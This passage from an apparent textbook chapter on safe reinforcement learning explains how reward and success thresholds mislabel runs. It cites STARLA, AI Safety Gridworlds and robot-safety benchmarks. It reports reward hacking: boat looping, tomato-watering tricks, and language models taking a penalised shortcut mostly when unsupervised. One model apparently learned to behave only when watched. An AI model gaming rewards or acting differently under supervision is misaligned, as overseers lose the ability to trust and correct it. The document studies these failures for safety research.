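A threshold on return can label a harmless run unsafe when the reward measures performance, as it did with the slow warehouse cart. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) distinguish a reward fault, where an episode's return is at or below a threshold, from a functional fault, where the episode contains an unsafe state, whatever its return. In their example, a self-driving car earns a positive reward when it drives faster than 60 miles per hour and a negative one when it drives slower. A car that stays at 25 miles per hour has a reward fault, though it may harm nobody. A fast car can collect a high reward before it crashes.

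Their testing method, STARLA, searches for functional faults with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising candidates. It starts with recorded episodes and creates new ones in two ways:

- Crossover cuts two episodes at states where the agent's action values are nearly the same, and joins the beginning of each to the end of the other.
- Mutation slightly changes one state in an episode and lets the agent continue from there.

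STARLA's search uses three scores, which favour episodes with a low return, episodes in which a classifier predicts a functional fault, and episodes in which the agent was unsure which action to take. A low return only suggests a fault, and the other two scores help find faults in episodes with a high return. STARLA then runs the most suspicious episodes to check that the agent would really behave that way and that the fault occurs.

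Zolfagharian and colleagues tested two agents, one of them in Cart-Pole. It earned 1 for each step the pole stayed upright, up to 200, and averaged 124. Moving the cart more than 2.4 units from the centre counted as a functional fault, but dropping the pole did not. A safe run that drops the pole early can therefore earn less than an unsafe run that balances it for longer and then moves the cart past the limit, as with Singh and Easwaran's cart-pole reward.

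In Mountain Car, each step gave a reward of −1, and crossing the left border was a functional fault that ended the episode with the lowest reward. Return is a better guide to danger there, but a car that harmlessly runs out of time after 200 steps gets −200, which may be just as low.

The table gives the average number of functional faults found with the same number of executed episodes. The larger budgets include the random episodes that STARLA needs to start its search.

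| Task | Episodes | STARLA | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA found between 11 and 32 percent more faults than random testing. About 33 percent of ordinary Cart-Pole episodes and 13 percent of Mountain Car episodes had a functional fault, so these agents were very unsafe even without the search. STARLA's counts can't be used to estimate the violation probability, because its search is designed to select bad episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues left reward faults to future work, so the experiment doesn't measure how often reward faults and functional faults coincide.

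### Visible and hidden reward

An earlier set of experiments did measure how far reward and safety can diverge. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small grid environments with two scores. The agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want, including safety. In four of the environments, the two scores differ as follows:

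- **Boat race.** The boat earns 3 each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, but performance counts progress around the track. Moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much as completing laps.
- **Absent supervisor.** A short cut crosses a tile with a penalty of 30. The agent receives the penalty only when a supervisor is present, in half of the episodes, but performance always includes it.
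- **Tomato watering.** The agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. It can put a bucket over its head, which makes all of them look watered.
- **Side effects.** The quickest way to the goal pushes a box into a position from which the agent can't move it back. Only the performance function penalises this.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each of four environments. Both learned to earn a high visible reward in all of them but performed poorly on the hidden measure. The boat race is the clearest case against a return threshold. With a penalty of 1 per step, a boat that completes laps and one that goes back and forth over a single arrow can both earn 50 in 100 steps, so every threshold gives them the same label.

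The hidden score, too, measures more than safety. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing, which is safe in these environments, may score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. A threshold on the hidden score could therefore also label a harmless run unsafe.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) repeated the experiment with four language models from 2025, which received the grids as text. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps. The prompts did not explain the goal, the rewards or the dangers.

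| Environment | Model | Visible reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Off-switch | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

If the penalties are the same as in the original, an agent that always takes the shortcut would average a gap of 15 in the absent-supervisor task, because half the episodes leave out a penalty of 30. The four models had gaps between 13.5 and 17.1, so they apparently crossed the tile in nearly every unsupervised episode.

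The off-switch task shows the opposite error. The direct route crosses a tile that stops the agent half the time, and the agent can detour to a button that disables the interruption. The designers want it to leave the button alone, so interrupted episodes don't count against its performance. An interrupted run still loses 1 per step until the episode ends, so a return threshold would probably label it unsafe, although accepting the interruption is the desired behaviour. Qwen3-235B-Thinking accepted interruptions because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked onto it.

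The poor results are partly due to missing instructions. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They conclude that the prompt is not the main cause, because the Thinking model reached 48.4 without being told the goal. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

In the boat race, smaller models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained directly on the visible reward, reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden one near 0. In the absent-supervisor task, two of three training runs of the 7-billion model ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden one of about 10, while the 14-billion model reached about 40 and 25, so the gap was 15 in both cases. An agent that always took the short cut would be penalised in supervised episodes and could average a visible reward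 of at most 35. The larger model's 40 therefore suggests that it had learned to avoid the short cut when supervised and take it otherwise. A threshold that treats higher return as safer would have counted this as an improvement.

### Successful but unsafe

Many robot benchmarks record only whether the robot completed its task, which amounts to a return of 0 or 1. Labelling failures "unsafe" and successes "safe" mislabels any safe failures and unsafe successes. Lyu and colleagues report both kinds of error for four robot policies, and the last column gives their sum.

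| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 43% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 44% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 44% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 43% |

The success label has about the same error rate for all four policies, though they differ greatly in quality. For the weaker policies, a larger share of the errors are unsafe runs labelled safe.

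Success carries some information about safety. Across 18,000 simulated runs, Fan and colleagues found a violation in 58 percent of failures and 22 percent of successes. But successes were so much more common that they made up about two thirds of all unsafe runs. On the tabletop tasks, the 15 policies with success rates above 90 percent were unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of their runs.

Some of these verdicts may result more from the limits than from the policies. Every successful run of every policy broke a limit in one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, so the task may be impossible to complete within the limits. Still, the labels were useful for training. Fan and colleagues trained one policy to prefer safe successes to unsafe ones, and its share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent on average, while its success rate fell only from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. Success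 labels alone could not have taught this preference, because both runs in every training pair had succeeded.

The problem affects computer-use agents as well as robots. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave an agent 45 ordinary tasks in environments where careless actions could violate a constraint. It completed 62.2 percent safely and 37.8 percent unsafely. Because it completed every task, a success threshold would have labelled every run "safe".

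### Which step was at fault

Even a correct "unsafe" label doesn't show which step caused the harm. RLSF attributes the harm to a whole segment, while TraCeS's learned costs tend to peak where the total crosses the budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) instead estimates how likely each state-action pair is to lead to an unsafe state. Its episodes end at the first unsafe state, so the budget is 0.

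An ordinary classifier would need examples of pairs that never lead to harm, which are hard to identify. Zhang and Guo therefore train a classifier F to tell pairs from unsafe trajectories apart from pairs drawn from all trajectories. By Bayes' theorem, the risk is then

p = F/(1 − F),

with F limited to values between 0 and 0.5. Suppose 30 percent of trajectories are unsafe, and a certain pair makes up 3 percent of the steps in those trajectories but 1 percent of steps overall. Its F is 0.009/0.019, or about 0.47, and its risk is 0.9.

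The method predicts violations but doesn't identify which action caused them. Like RLSF, it can mark down a harmless first action just because unsafe runs share it. The printed algorithm stores only the last pair before each violation as an unsafe example, so the classifier mainly learns to recognise the final step, when it may be too late to prevent the harm.

Zhang and Guo stop a training episode when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold η, which is 0.9 in their experiments. They also subtract λp from the reward at each step. To decide how large λ must be, they assume that the risk rises linearly along an unsafe trajectory and reaches 1 at the end. If the trajectory has H steps and the risk starts at p₀, it crosses the threshold after about

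T = ⌊H(η − p₀)/(1 − p₀)⌋

steps. The cart's late sprint, continued until the cart goes over the edge, provides a test. The table compares the linear assumption with the risk if the cart drives as safely as possible after each action.

| Step | State | Action | Next state | Margin B afterwards | Actual risk | Linear risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (12, 0) | speed up | (11, 1) | 11 | 0 | 0.00 |
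| 1 | (11, 1) | speed up | (9, 2) | 8 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | (9, 2) | keep speed | (7, 2) | 6 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 3 | (7, 2) | keep speed | (5, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 4 | (5, 2) | speed up | (2, 3) | −1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 5 | (2, 3) | brake | (0, 2) | −1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 6 | (0, 2) | brake | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0.86 |

With H = 7 and p₀ = 0, the formula gives T = 6, but the fatal action, the one that makes the barrier function B negative, is at step 4. A warning at step 6 would come too late for braking to help.

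The risk also depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. If the policy always drove this way, the risk would be 1 from the first step, and the formula would divide by zero. Risk can even fall as a failure approaches. Suppose a robot has a 1 percent chance of slipping at each of 100 steps, and its state includes the time left. Its risk of slipping before the end is 63 percent at the start, 39 percent halfway through and 1 percent at the last step, even in a run where it slips then. The brief force violations that Fan and colleagues recorded don't fit a linear rise either, since the safety margin showed little gradual decline beforehand.

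The assumption has a large effect on the penalty. Zhang and Guo require

λ > (1 − γᴴ)(r_max − r_min) / [η γᵀ(1 − γᴴ⁻ᵀ)].

For H = 100, γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and p₀ = 0.1, the linear assumption gives T = 88 and a minimum penalty of about 15. If the risk crosses 0.9 only at the last step, T is 99 and the minimum penalty is about 191.

The method worked fairly well despite this. Across four simulated robots, with three training runs each, it balanced return and violations better than SMBPO on two and slightly worse on the other two. It did much better than two methods that also use no model of the motion. But stopping early makes false alarms hard to correct. If the classifier wrongly labels a pair dangerous, training episodes end before the agent tries it, so the agent collects no evidence that the pair is safe.
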